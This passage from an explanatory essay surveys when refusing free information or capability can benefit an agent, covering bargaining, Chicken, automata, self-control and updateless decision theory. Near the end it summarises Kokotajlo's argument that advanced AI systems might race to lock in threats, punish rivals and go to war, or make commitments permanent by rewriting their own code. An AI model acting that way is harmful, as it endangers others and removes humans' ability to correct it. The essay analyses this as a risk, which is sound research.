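| No oracle | 0 | 0 | Always | 2.00 |
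| 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Always | 2.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Always | 2.33 |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 67% of the time | 1.56 |
| 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 33% of the time | 0.78 |

The guesser's payoff is highest when a one-in-three chance costs exactly one third. The payoff falls at lower prices, and below about 0.29 the guesser would be better off if the oracle didn't exist. The payoff approaches zero as the price does.

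The guesser never buys more than a one-in-three chance, however cheap information gets, because the hider adjusts how often it enters. If the hider always entered, the guesser would buy more, and the hider would lose by entering. But the guesser would buy nothing if the hider never entered, which would make entering safe again. In equilibrium, the hider enters just often enough that the guesser has no reason to buy more or less than a one-in-three chance, so the hider enters less often as information gets cheaper.

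In this model the hider knows what the oracle charges but never sees how much the guesser pays, and knowing the price is enough to make the hider stay away. A guesser that was better at working out hiding places on its own would be in much the same position as one with a cheaper oracle. So the example applies to capability as well as to information, and an agent can lose by being known to be good at finding things out, even if it hasn't found anything out yet.

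Cheaper information helped the buyer in most of the other games that Young and Belmonte examined. Here it hurts because the hider has a safe option that leaves the guesser with nothing. In their version without that option, the hider can only change how often it uses each place, and the guesser still gets something from every round.

### What people do in the laboratory

These results assume that players reason perfectly about each other. A few experiments have tested whether real people would see a reason to turn down free information.

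Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, used a set-up much like Osborne's, with two possible games in place of two states. They put people in pairs, showed each pair both games, and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, at no cost, which one they were about to play. Each person was told the other's choice before play began. The experiment had three environments: one where the players' interests agreed in both games, one where they conflicted in both, and one where they agreed in one game and conflicted in the other.

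Kandel and colleagues found that people understood that free information could hurt them and that declining it could lead the other player to cooperate more. The pattern of refusals also fitted the predictions for rational players.

An earlier experiment suggests that people don't realize this straight away. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had pairs of players in Copenhagen divide 100 points. Each player demanded some number of points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they demanded, and otherwise both got nothing. The second player had to decide in advance whether to see the first player's demand before making their own.

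In theory, a second player who looks does very badly. If the first player demands 99, the second can do no better than take the remaining 1 point, and a first player who expects this will demand at least 99. A first player who knows that the second isn't looking can't exploit them this way. Any two demands that add up to 100 are then in equilibrium, and Poulsen and Roos assumed that players would settle on an even split because it stands out. On that assumption, the second player gains about 50 points by refusing to look. But if the first player can't tell whether the second has refused, refusing can't influence the demand, and the second player should look.

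People played 15 rounds, each with a new random partner. When the first player could see a refusal to look, the share of second players who refused rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% by the end, averaging 70.7%. When the first player couldn't see it, an average of 18.2% refused. In another version, second players decided whether to look only after the first player had made the demand, and 11.2% refused.

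The theory predicts the large gap between visible and invisible refusals, which is hard to explain by a general dislike of information. When others could see a refusal, most second players still looked at first and changed their minds only after repeated play, so someone who faced this choice only once would probably get it wrong. When refusing would do no good, most people saw from the beginning that they should look.

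People may also still want information that costs them money. Jamison and Karlan (2005), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidders who didn't know how much the item was worth to one another made more profit than bidders who did. When people could then choose between the two sets of rules, half still chose the one that made this information public. One possible reason is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown odds. If so, some people want information for its own sake, and an experiment that counts how many people refuse information will understate how many realize it can hurt them.

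### What the informed player has to lose

A player's information can also affect how much others tell it. An employer, for example, may judge applicants partly by the education they chose to get. A free public test before that choice gives the employer some information directly, but it may also change who gets which education, so that the employer learns less from applicants' choices. Whitmeyer studied games of this kind, assuming that the players always reach the equilibrium that is best for the player receiving the message. If that player values the message only for its information and there are two possible states, early information never hurts that player, but it can when there are three states and three possible actions.

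Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, also give examples in which information helps both players, helps only the player who gets it, helps only the other player, or hurts both. Sasaki, in *Ignorance as a Commitment Device*, argues that the harmful cases arise under broad conditions, not just in hand-picked examples. Bassan and colleagues found only one class of games free of these surprises, zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and even there the result holds only under certain conditions.

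Two-player zero-sum games are different because each player's equilibrium payoff equals their guarantee, which is the most they can be sure of getting on average, whatever the other player does. Savage's argument does work for the guarantee, so information can't lower it or, in these games, the equilibrium payoff.

In other games, a player can get more than the guarantee, and information puts only this surplus at risk. Learning the state in Osborne's game raises Player 2's guarantee from 0.2 to 0.3. But before that, Player 2 was getting 2, and the extra 1.8 depended on Player 1 choosing B. Ana can be sure of 5 by refusing every deal, but the other 2.07 depended on Ben sharing. The guesser's guarantee is 0, so its whole payoff depended on the hider entering.

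In each case, another party was doing something that benefited the agent, but stopped because it knew that the agent had certain information or could easily get it. This left the agent with only its guarantee. An agent that already gets only its guarantee can't be made worse off by what others know about its knowledge.

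## The view that weakness can be a bargaining strength

Losing an ability can never raise the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, because it leaves the agent fewer ways to protect itself. But it can raise the payoff the agent actually gets, if others respond by giving way. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and that greater intelligence, wealth or physical power can put a negotiator at a disadvantage. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

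### Being unable to give way

In an example from Schelling, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer offers $16,000 and swears not to go higher. The seller has no reason to believe this, since the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

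The seller might spoil the plan by paying the third party a modest sum to call off the bet, so the buyer needs an inability that nobody can easily undo. The seller also has to see and understand it, or else it is what Schelling called a "needless surrender of flexibility."

The buyer in this example limits its own options on purpose, but an unplanned inability can work just as well. A government that can't collect its own taxes may get foreign aid that a better-run government wouldn't. Schelling compared such cases to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about which party to an accident was still able to prevent it. If one driver is going too fast to stop and a second driver sees this, only the second can prevent a crash, and so has to yield.

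Being unable to receive or understand a message can also help. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives who are impossible to reach, and a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who doesn't understand it. But this inability protects people only if the other side knows about it before making the threat. Someone who is out of town when an irrevocable threat arrives will suffer the consequences anyway.

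### Chicken in numbers

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. These are their payoffs, with Driver 1's first:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver swerves half the time. Going straight then gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, and swerving gives 3 or 1. Both average 2, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy.

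Now suppose Driver 1's steering locks, and Driver 2 can see this. Driver 2 gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves and Driver 1 gets 4. Because Driver 1 can no longer swerve, its guaranteed payoff has fallen from 1 to 0, but its actual payoff has doubled from the average of 2. The gain depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a driver who was going to get 4 anyway gains nothing from the lock.

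If Driver 2 doesn't know about the lock, it still swerves only half the time, and Driver 1 averages 2 as before. But Driver 2 doesn't have to be certain that the steering is locked; it should swerve if it thinks a lock is more likely than not. If p is the probability that Driver 1 will swerve, Driver 2 averages 1 + 2p by swerving and 4p by going straight, so swerving is better when p is below one half. A driver with working steering would then also get 4 by going straight, which gives strong players a reason to imitate weak ones.

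If both drivers lock their steering, they crash and get 0 each. Suppose each decides whether to lock without knowing the other's choice, and that if neither locks, they play the equilibrium that gives each an average of 2. Let q be the probability that the other driver locks. A driver who locks gets 4 if the other can still swerve and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4(1 − q). A driver who doesn't lock gets an average of 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. The two averages are equal when q is two thirds.

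In one equilibrium, each driver locks two thirds of the time and averages 1.33. If neither could lock, they would average 2, and the chance of a crash would be 25% instead of about 47%. Schelling described the same danger for two people who bargain by letter. Each may sign a final offer before receiving the other's, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

### Turning down a better computer

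*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) applies this reasoning to computing power. Two players each choose whether to factor the same large number. A player who factors it gets 1. If only one player factors it, the other gets 3, and if neither does, both lose 10. Suppose Player 2 has a quantum computer that can factor the number and Player 1 has only an ordinary computer that can't. Player 2 has to factor it to avoid losing 10, and Player 1 gets 3.

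If Player 1 had a quantum computer too, there would be three equilibria. Player 1 would still get 3 in one of them, but only 1 in each of the others. Seeman concludes that Player 1 would refuse the computer even as a gift. That conclusion depends on Seeman's rule of comparing the worst equilibria before and after the change. If Player 1 were confident that Player 2 would keep factoring, Player 1 would have no reason to refuse.

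Seeman's second example doesn't depend on this rule, because it has only one equilibrium before the change and one after:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Player 1 picks the row and does better with Bottom whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 therefore picks Left, and Player 1 gets 3. Now suppose that playing Top takes a lot of computing, and that a faster machine reduces this burden, adding 2 to both of Player 1's payoffs in that row. Player 1 now gets 4 or 0 from Top and still gets 3 or −1 from Bottom, so Player 1 will always choose Top. Player 2 responds with Right, and Player 1 gets 0.

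None of Player 1's payoffs in the table went down, yet Player 1 ends up 3 worse off. Before the improvement, Player 2 avoided Right because Player 1 was sure to answer it with Bottom, which would leave both with −1. With the faster machine, Player 1 would no longer answer Right with Bottom.

### Blackmail by a simple machine

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, found a similar effect in repeated games and called it "the tyranny of the weak". One player has unlimited computing power. The other must play through a finite automaton, which Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, describes as the simplest theoretical model of a computer. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state determines the automaton's next move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. Gilboa and Samet required the automaton to be connected, meaning that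 the opponent can bring it from any state to any other through some series of moves.

The game goes on forever, and each player cares about its long-run average payoff. The unlimited player can therefore test the machine for thousands of rounds without lowering that average. The tests also can't do permanent damage, because a connected machine can always return to its earlier states. Once the unlimited player can predict the machine, it can steer the machine into the repeating pattern with the best payoff for itself, while continuing to test less and less often in case the prediction is wrong.

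This is a dominant strategy for the unlimited player: it does at least as well as any other strategy against every machine the limited player might use. But it also makes the unlimited player predictable, so the limited player can choose a machine against which the unlimited player's most profitable pattern of play is also very good for the limited player. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. In repeated Chicken, the limited player can do this with a single-state machine that always goes straight. The unlimited player learns this and swerves every time, so the limited player gets 4 per round and the unlimited player gets 1.

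Blackmail can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

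One five-state machine defects until the opponent cooperates, and then cooperates for one round. If the opponent also cooperates in that round, the machine starts again. If the opponent defects, the machine defects for three rounds, whatever the opponent does, and then starts again.

An opponent that always defects gets 1 per round. An opponent that cooperates at first and then defects when the machine cooperates gets 0, 4, 1, 1 and 1, averaging 1.4. An opponent that always cooperates alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5, which is the best it can do. The machine then averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

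A player with unlimited computing power could follow the same rule, but its opponent might hold out for a better split, expecting the player to give in. According to Seeman, the limited player has an advantage because its limits make its threat credible. The result depends just as much on the opponent's ability, since an opponent that could only defect would hold the five-state machine to 1 per round. The argument also relies on the game never ending, because in a short game the opponent might not have enough rounds left to benefit from what it learned.

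### Too simple to count to the last round

Suppose two players both know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in round 99, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players with unlimited computing power therefore defect throughout and get a total payoff of 100 each, although cooperating throughout would give them 300 each.

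Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that this argument can fail when the players' strategies have limited complexity. In the simplest version, which Aaronson describes, both players are automata with at least two states but fewer states than the game has rounds.

A machine needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. If both players use this machine for 100 rounds, each gets 300. The only way to do better against it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gives 301. Starting to defect one round earlier gives 299.

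A machine that defects for the first time in round 100 has to distinguish that round from the 99 before it. As long as the other player cooperates, the machine receives the same input every round. If it has fewer than 100 states, it has to return to an earlier state by round 100, and it then repeats the same cooperative moves. Neither player can carry out the one profitable deviation, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium.

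The two-state machine is not connected because it can never go back to cooperating. An unlimited player that tested the machine by defecting once would permanently lose the machine's cooperation, which is why Gilboa and Samet's argument requires connected machines.

Cooperation is possible even if only one player is limited, as long as the other knows it. Suppose Player 1 can use only two states and Player 2 has no limit. Player 2 can cooperate until Player 1 defects, and defect in round 100 regardless. If Player 1 uses the two-state machine, Player 2 gets 301 and Player 1 gets 297. Player 1 could gain only by defecting first in round 99 or 100, and it can't count that high. If it could count to 100 and Player 2 knew this, both would defect in every round and get 100, which is 197 points less for Player 1.

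Neyman's 1985 result also covers machines that can easily count the rounds. Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* states roughly that if the number of states lies between the k-th root and the k-th power of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. With k = 10, the average is more than 2.9.

These larger machines start by exchanging coded series of moves, and each must answer the other's code correctly. Being ready for every possible code uses up the states a machine would need to count the rounds. But Halpern reports that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved constant defection is the only equilibrium if both machines have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, where n is the number of rounds. For 100 rounds that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states, so a player can be extremely powerful and still be limited enough for cooperation.

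Neyman points out that real people often cooperate in such games. His theorem is a less convincing explanation of this, since people can keep track of ten rounds and don't usually start a ten-round game with a coded sequence of moves.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

Each of these games has an outcome that both players want to avoid, such as a crash or endless defection. A weak player can benefit because the stronger one would rather give way than let that outcome happen. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is bad for both players, so the weak player has nothing to threaten with.

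Gilboa and Samet proved that in a repeated zero-sum game, an unlimited player can push any finite automaton down to its security level, the most the automaton could be sure of getting if its opponent knew each of its moves in advance. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. An unlimited player that has worked out how the machine plays wins every round, so the machine averages −1. Two unlimited players would choose at random and average 0, so the machine gets 1 less per round because it is limited. Seeman proved a companion result that in two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, raising a player's payoffs can't lower what that player gets in equilibrium.

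A small disadvantage in computing power may still do a player little harm in these games. Neyman reports a theorem by Ben-Porath that a larger machine gains almost nothing in the long run unless it is exponentially larger. The player with the smaller machine can toss coins to pick a long series of moves in advance and have the machine repeat it, and the larger machine has too few states to learn the series. In matching pennies, if the smaller machine has n states, the larger one can win nearly every round once its size grows at a faster exponential rate than 2ⁿ, which is about a billion for n = 30.

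Weaker players also have no general advantage in other models of competition. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) studies a contest to name the larger number in which slow computing reduces the payoff, and finds equilibria in which the player with more computing power wins. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) models AI agents that can choose to use less computing power than they have. In matching pennies, this choice leaves no equilibrium, so holding back is not a stable strategy for either agent.

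## The view that ignorance protects an agent from its later choices

Osborne's Player 2 loses by learning the state because Player 1 reacts. An agent acting alone can also lose by learning something, if it will later make choices it would not now make for itself. Savage's argument depends on the agent later carrying out the plan that looked best beforehand, and an agent whose preferences change over time can't count on doing that.

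### Plans that a later self abandons

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who makes the best possible plan today generally won't follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected. People give less weight to a pleasure or pain the further away it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes.

Suppose someone values any future pleasure half as much as the same pleasure today. They can have either 10 units of pleasure on day 30 or 15 units on day 31. On day 1 these are worth 5 and 7.5 to them, so they plan to wait for the 15. On day 30 the 10 is worth its full value, while the 15 is still worth 7.5, so they take the 10 even though they have learned nothing new.

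In Strotz's model, a person is sure to avoid this problem only if they discount the future at a constant rate. If each day of delay takes 10% off the value, then on both day 1 and day 30 the 15 units are worth 1.35 times as much as the 10 units.

Strotz described two things people can do if they foresee the problem. They can precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. They can also plan consistently, by choosing the best of the plans they will actually follow.

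Strotz thought that people would precommit much more often if they were certain about the future. Since they aren't, they also want to keep their options open in case their tastes or opportunities change. His model left out uncertainty, so it didn't cover the possibility of controlling a later self by controlling what that self knows.

### Staying ignorant to stay disciplined

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, added that possibility. In their model, a person can repeatedly consume something that may harm them later, and can learn for free how harmful it is.

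Here is a simple case. Tomorrow a person can have a pleasure worth 2, which may cause a harm of 10 at some later time. Tomorrow's self will enjoy the pleasure at full value but give the harm only half weight. Today's self sees both as lying in the future, so it discounts them equally and compares 2 with 10. These are the values of indulging, for different probabilities of harm:

| Probability of harm | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self | What the later self does |
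|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1.5 | Indulges |
| 0.30 | −1 | 0.5 | Indulges |
| 0.45 | −2.5 | −0.25 | Abstains |
| 0.60 | −4 | −1 | Abstains |

The two selves agree except when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.4. In that range the later self indulges and the earlier self wishes it wouldn't.

Suppose the probability of harm is either 0.3 or 0.6, and the person thinks these equally likely. Without further information, the person estimates the probability at 0.45, so the later self abstains and the payoff is 0. If the person learns the true probability, the later self abstains at 0.6 but indulges at 0.3, which the earlier self values at −1. Learning therefore lowers the earlier self's expected payoff by 0.5, although the information is free and accurate.

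The loss depends on the numbers. If the two possible probabilities were 0.1 and 0.8, they would still average 0.45, but learning would be worth 0.5 to the earlier self. The later self would indulge only at 0.1, where both selves want it to. Learning would also do no harm if the earlier self could bind the later one to abstain at 0.3, so ignorance is useful here as a substitute for that commitment.

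But the later self would like to know the probability, because looking gives it an even chance of learning that the probability is 0.3 and enjoying something it values at 0.5. Looking is therefore worth 0.25 to it. If the information is still available tomorrow, the earlier self gains nothing by avoiding it today.

Carrillo and Mariotti's answer depends on the temptation coming back. Suppose the person faces the same choice every day and never forgets what they learn. Looking still gives today's self an expected gain of 0.25 from today's choice. But if the probability turns out to be 0.3, every later self will indulge too. Today's self gives each of those indulgences half weight and so values it at −0.5. Before looking, this amounts to an expected loss of 0.25 for each later day. With two or more days to come, the total expected loss is larger than the gain, so today's self is better off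 not looking.

This reasoning works only if today's self expects the later ones not to look. If tomorrow's self is going to look anyway, today's self may as well look now and take the 0.25. So there can be one equilibrium in which no self looks and another in which every self does. Carrillo and Mariotti proved that in their model every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all the selves than the one with complete learning. In the simple case, ignorance could not last if the final day were known. The last self would certainly look, so each earlier self would look too, by the same backward reasoning that ends cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

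A person with this problem may do best with partial information. Suppose the probability of harm could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, each equally likely. With no information, the average is 0.33, so the later self indulges, which the earlier self values at −1.33. With full information, the later self indulges at 0.1 and 0.3, and the earlier self's expected value is 0 because the gain at 0.1 cancels the loss at 0.3. Now suppose a label shows only "low" for 0.1 and "high" for 0.3 or 0.6. After "high", the average probability is 0.45, so the later self abstains. It indulges only at 0.1, which gives the earlier self an expected value of 0.33.

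*Information Nudges and Self-Control* extends Carrillo and Mariotti's model to find the best such label. For any distribution of risks, a warning with a single cutoff does at least as well for the consumer as any other honest message. Someone without a bias towards the present would do best with the exact figures. When the bias is strong, the label's designer may have to leave out people at moderate risk to keep the warning alarming enough, and those people then go on consuming something that harms them.

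Experiments show that people turn down free information about temptations, but not always for self-discipline. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of people about to eat a restaurant-style meal chose not to learn how many calories it contained. Those at risk among them ate significantly more as a result, so their ignorance served as an excuse to indulge. The number of people who refuse information doesn't show whether they want such an excuse or, as in Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a way to restrain themselves.

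People can also be tempted by information itself. *Information and Temptation* (2023) reports an experiment in which people could pay for a commitment device and, a day later, had to decide whether to turn information down. Those who had been willing to pay more found it harder to refuse, judging by how long they deliberated. This suggests that some people foresee the difficulty, as anyone who precommits must in Strotz's theory.

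### When someone predicts the later choice

An agent with stable preferences can have a similar problem if others base their actions on what they expect it to do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case that decision theorists now call Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in a desert without cash. A driver offers a ride into town for $100, payable on arrival. The traveller cares only about themselves and can't lie convincingly. Once they are in town, paying will bring them no benefit, so they won't pay. The driver can see this and leaves them in the desert.

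The traveller wants to survive and keep the $100 throughout, so only their knowledge changes when they arrive and learn they are safe. Suppose instead that the traveller rides blindfolded, and the driver asks for the money at some point without saying whether they have arrived. The traveller will pay, because if they refuse, the driver might leave them in the desert. The driver can rely on this and so has a reason to offer the ride. Like the visible incapacity that Schelling recommended to negotiators, the blindfold makes the traveller's promise believable.

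In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent is asked to pay without having received anything, unlike the hitchhiker, who has already had the ride. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. After the toss, Omega explains all this to the agent for the first time and reports that the coin landed tails.

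Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, the agent knows that it won't receive the $10,000 whatever it does. Paying now means losing $100, and refusing costs nothing. An agent that conditionalises on what it has learned and then maximises expected utility will refuse. Omega would have predicted this, so such an agent gets nothing on heads either.

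Learning how the coin landed therefore costs this agent $4,950 in expectation. If Omega asked for the money without revealing the result, and returned it on heads, the same agent would pay. Good's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes act-state independence. The coin is independent of what the agent does, but whether Omega pays depends on how the agent would respond to learning the result.

Nesov suggests that an agent that knew about the game in advance could contract to lose $1,000 if it ever refused to pay. According to the online forum LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent should precommit if it can, and disagree only about what it should do if it hasn't. Those who would pay argue that an agent can't have the disposition, which is worth $4,950, without paying the $100 when asked.

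Parfit rejected this kind of inference. In another case, he imagined someone on a desert island who controls a neighbour by threatening to blow them both up. The neighbour escapes by becoming a person who visibly ignores all threats, which makes threatening pointless. But if the first person forgets this and makes a threat anyway, ignoring it kills them both over a coconut. Parfit held that ignoring the threat is irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who ignores threats.

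Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes a similar view of a game with two transparent boxes. One always contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Someone who sees the million can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and Schwarz considers that the rational choice. But almost everyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds the second box empty. Schwarz accepts that people who would leave the $1,000 behind usually end up richer, but denies that this makes their choice rational.

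*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise that treats paying as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory, and arrives at the same recommendations. The disagreement matters less for an agent designing its successor, because Parfit, Schwarz and their opponents could all agree that an agent expecting to meet Omega should build a successor that pays.

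### Choosing a policy before learning

An agent wouldn't need to avoid information if it could learn the result and still act on the plan that looked best beforehand. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), is based on this idea. In this theory, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy is best as judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything.

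McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a version of the procedure formally. For each policy f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest total. Then it looks at its actual observation and does whatever that policy prescribes.

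The agent still uses what it learns, so in the guessing problem its best policy is to follow the signal. The calculation differs from ordinary conditionalising only when something outside the agent depends on its whole policy. In counterfactual mugging, for example, paying on tails has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing on tails has an expected value of 0, so the agent pays.

Following a policy can be better than staying ignorant. In Osborne's game, Player 2 gets 2 by avoiding the information. Suppose instead that it learns the state but follows a policy of choosing L slightly more than half the time and its best column for that state the rest of the time. If Player 1 knows this policy, it expects slightly more than 1 from B and exactly 1 from T, so it chooses B. Player 2 then averages almost 2.5. But Player 1 has to be able to verify the policy, so an updateless agent gets no benefit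 from its reliability here unless Player 1 can recognise it as updateless.

### Which earlier standpoint, and how much to forget

Which policy looked best before learning may depend on how far back one goes. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950 if the agent meets Omega and nothing if it meets No-mega, while refusing is worth nothing with Omega and $10,000 with No-mega. For an agent that doesn't yet know which it will meet, paying is the better policy only if the agent gives No-mega a probability below about 0.33.

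Suppose an agent first thinks the two beings are equally likely, and then meets Omega. If it judges by its beliefs before the meeting, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475, so it should refuse. If it judges by its beliefs after the meeting but before the toss, it should pay. If it judges by its beliefs after the toss, it should refuse. The instruction not to update therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do unless it specifies which of these beliefs to use.

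Defenders can say that No-mega is far-fetched, and that an agent has much more reason to plan for people who reward reliability. But this is a claim about which prior is reasonable. A person has no obvious moment at which their beliefs count as their prior. A machine may have a definite starting point, but its early beliefs will contain mistakes. An updateless agent uses those beliefs to choose its policy, and can then respond to later evidence only as that policy allows.

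The problem is harder when the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a very distant digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can treat it like a coin toss and value a policy of paying at $4,950. Once the agent works out that the digit is odd, it knows that an even digit would be a contradiction. An ideal agent would have given an even digit probability 0 from the start, so it could never have valued the policy at $4,950.

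A bounded agent does have earlier standpoints of this kind, one for each amount of computing it might have done before fixing its policy. If it calculates for a long time first, it may already know that it is on the losing side. Fixing the policy very early avoids that problem, but the agent may then overlook something a little more thought would have revealed.

### Racing to commit

Foresight can cause the same difficulty between two players. Suppose Driver 2 in Chicken can predict exactly what Driver 1 will do, and Driver 1 knows this. If Driver 1 resolves to go straight, Driver 2 foresees it and swerves, just as if Driver 1's steering had visibly locked. Foresight reduces Driver 2's payoff to 1, from the average of 2 it would get if each driver swerved half the time.

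Driver 2 could prevent this by adopting an updateless policy of going straight whatever it foresees. If Driver 1 learns of the policy before committing, it swerves and Driver 2 gets 4. But if Driver 1 has already committed to going straight without thinking about Driver 2, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that such contests could be a serious danger among advanced AI systems. The argument concerns "consequentialists", which Kokotajlo defines as agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. These agents give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for them, even if the other side created the threat to exploit them. They also make threats when they expect others to give in.

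Among such agents, whoever commits first has a large advantage. An agent can be first in this sense without committing earlier in time, if it commits before thinking about the other agent and the other works out that commitment before making its own. The second agent then has to adapt. An agent that thinks carefully about its rivals may discover commitments that it will then give way to, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

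Agents who commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different formulas for fairness, so they go to war when they meet years later. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

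The formulas can give quite similar divisions. Suppose the systems have £100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. System A's utility is the amount of money it gets, and System B's is the square root of the amount it gets. The Nash solution gives A £66.70 and B £33.30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A £61.80 and B £38.20. If A has committed to the first and B to the second, their demands add up to £104.90, which is £4.90 more than is available, so both get nothing.

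One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would like to think longer, but each has a reason to stop thinking before the other does, so they may make their most important commitments while they still understand the situation poorly. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding. A machine that can rewrite its own code could make such a resolution permanent.

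Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that machines may be able to make and prove commitments more easily, and that some may be harder to retaliate against. Still, he ends the post by saying that it isn't certain the problem is a big one.

Another possible defence is to refuse to look, which is much how second players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment protected themselves. A blindfolded driver can't see the other driver lock the steering, and so has no reason to swerve in response. If each driver knows that the other is blindfolded, neither gains by locking. But a driver who wrongly expects the other to be watching may still lock the steering and cause a crash.

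An agent can also sometimes refuse unfair demands. Suppose two players have £10 to divide, and the responder considers £5 each fair. If the other player demands £6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than £5 on average, so committing to the demand early brings no advantage, and the responder doesn't need to punish it more heavily.

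The same rule makes small disagreements about fairness much less likely to prevent a deal. If System A demands £66.70 and System B thinks A deserves £61.80, B needs to refuse only about 7% of the time to ensure that A gains nothing by asking for the extra money. The probability of refusal rises with the gap between their ideas of fairness, so the rule is less effective when the gap is large. The rule also can't discourage a demand that the other side has already committed to. An opponent that expects most agents to give way might commit to demanding £9 before learning that this one won't.

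*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks that if both sides do race and end up with commitments that overlap a little, the proposed method might keep the overlap from escalating into a disaster.

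## The view that even a lone reasoner may refuse free information

An agent with fixed preferences and no rivals may still do better by turning down free information. Defenders of Good's theorem usually answer that the information was not really free or that the agent was following an irrational rule. The first answer settles some cases quickly, but the second has led to a long argument about what rationality requires.

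### Paying not to hear the ending

A taxi driver taking a passenger to a murder mystery play knows who the murderer is. The play is worth 10 to the passenger if they don't know the ending. If they knew, it would be worth only 4, and they would go to a restaurant instead, which is worth 6. The driver threatens to name the murderer unless he gets a large tip. The passenger should pay if the tip costs them less than 4, even though the information they would be paying to avoid is true and free.

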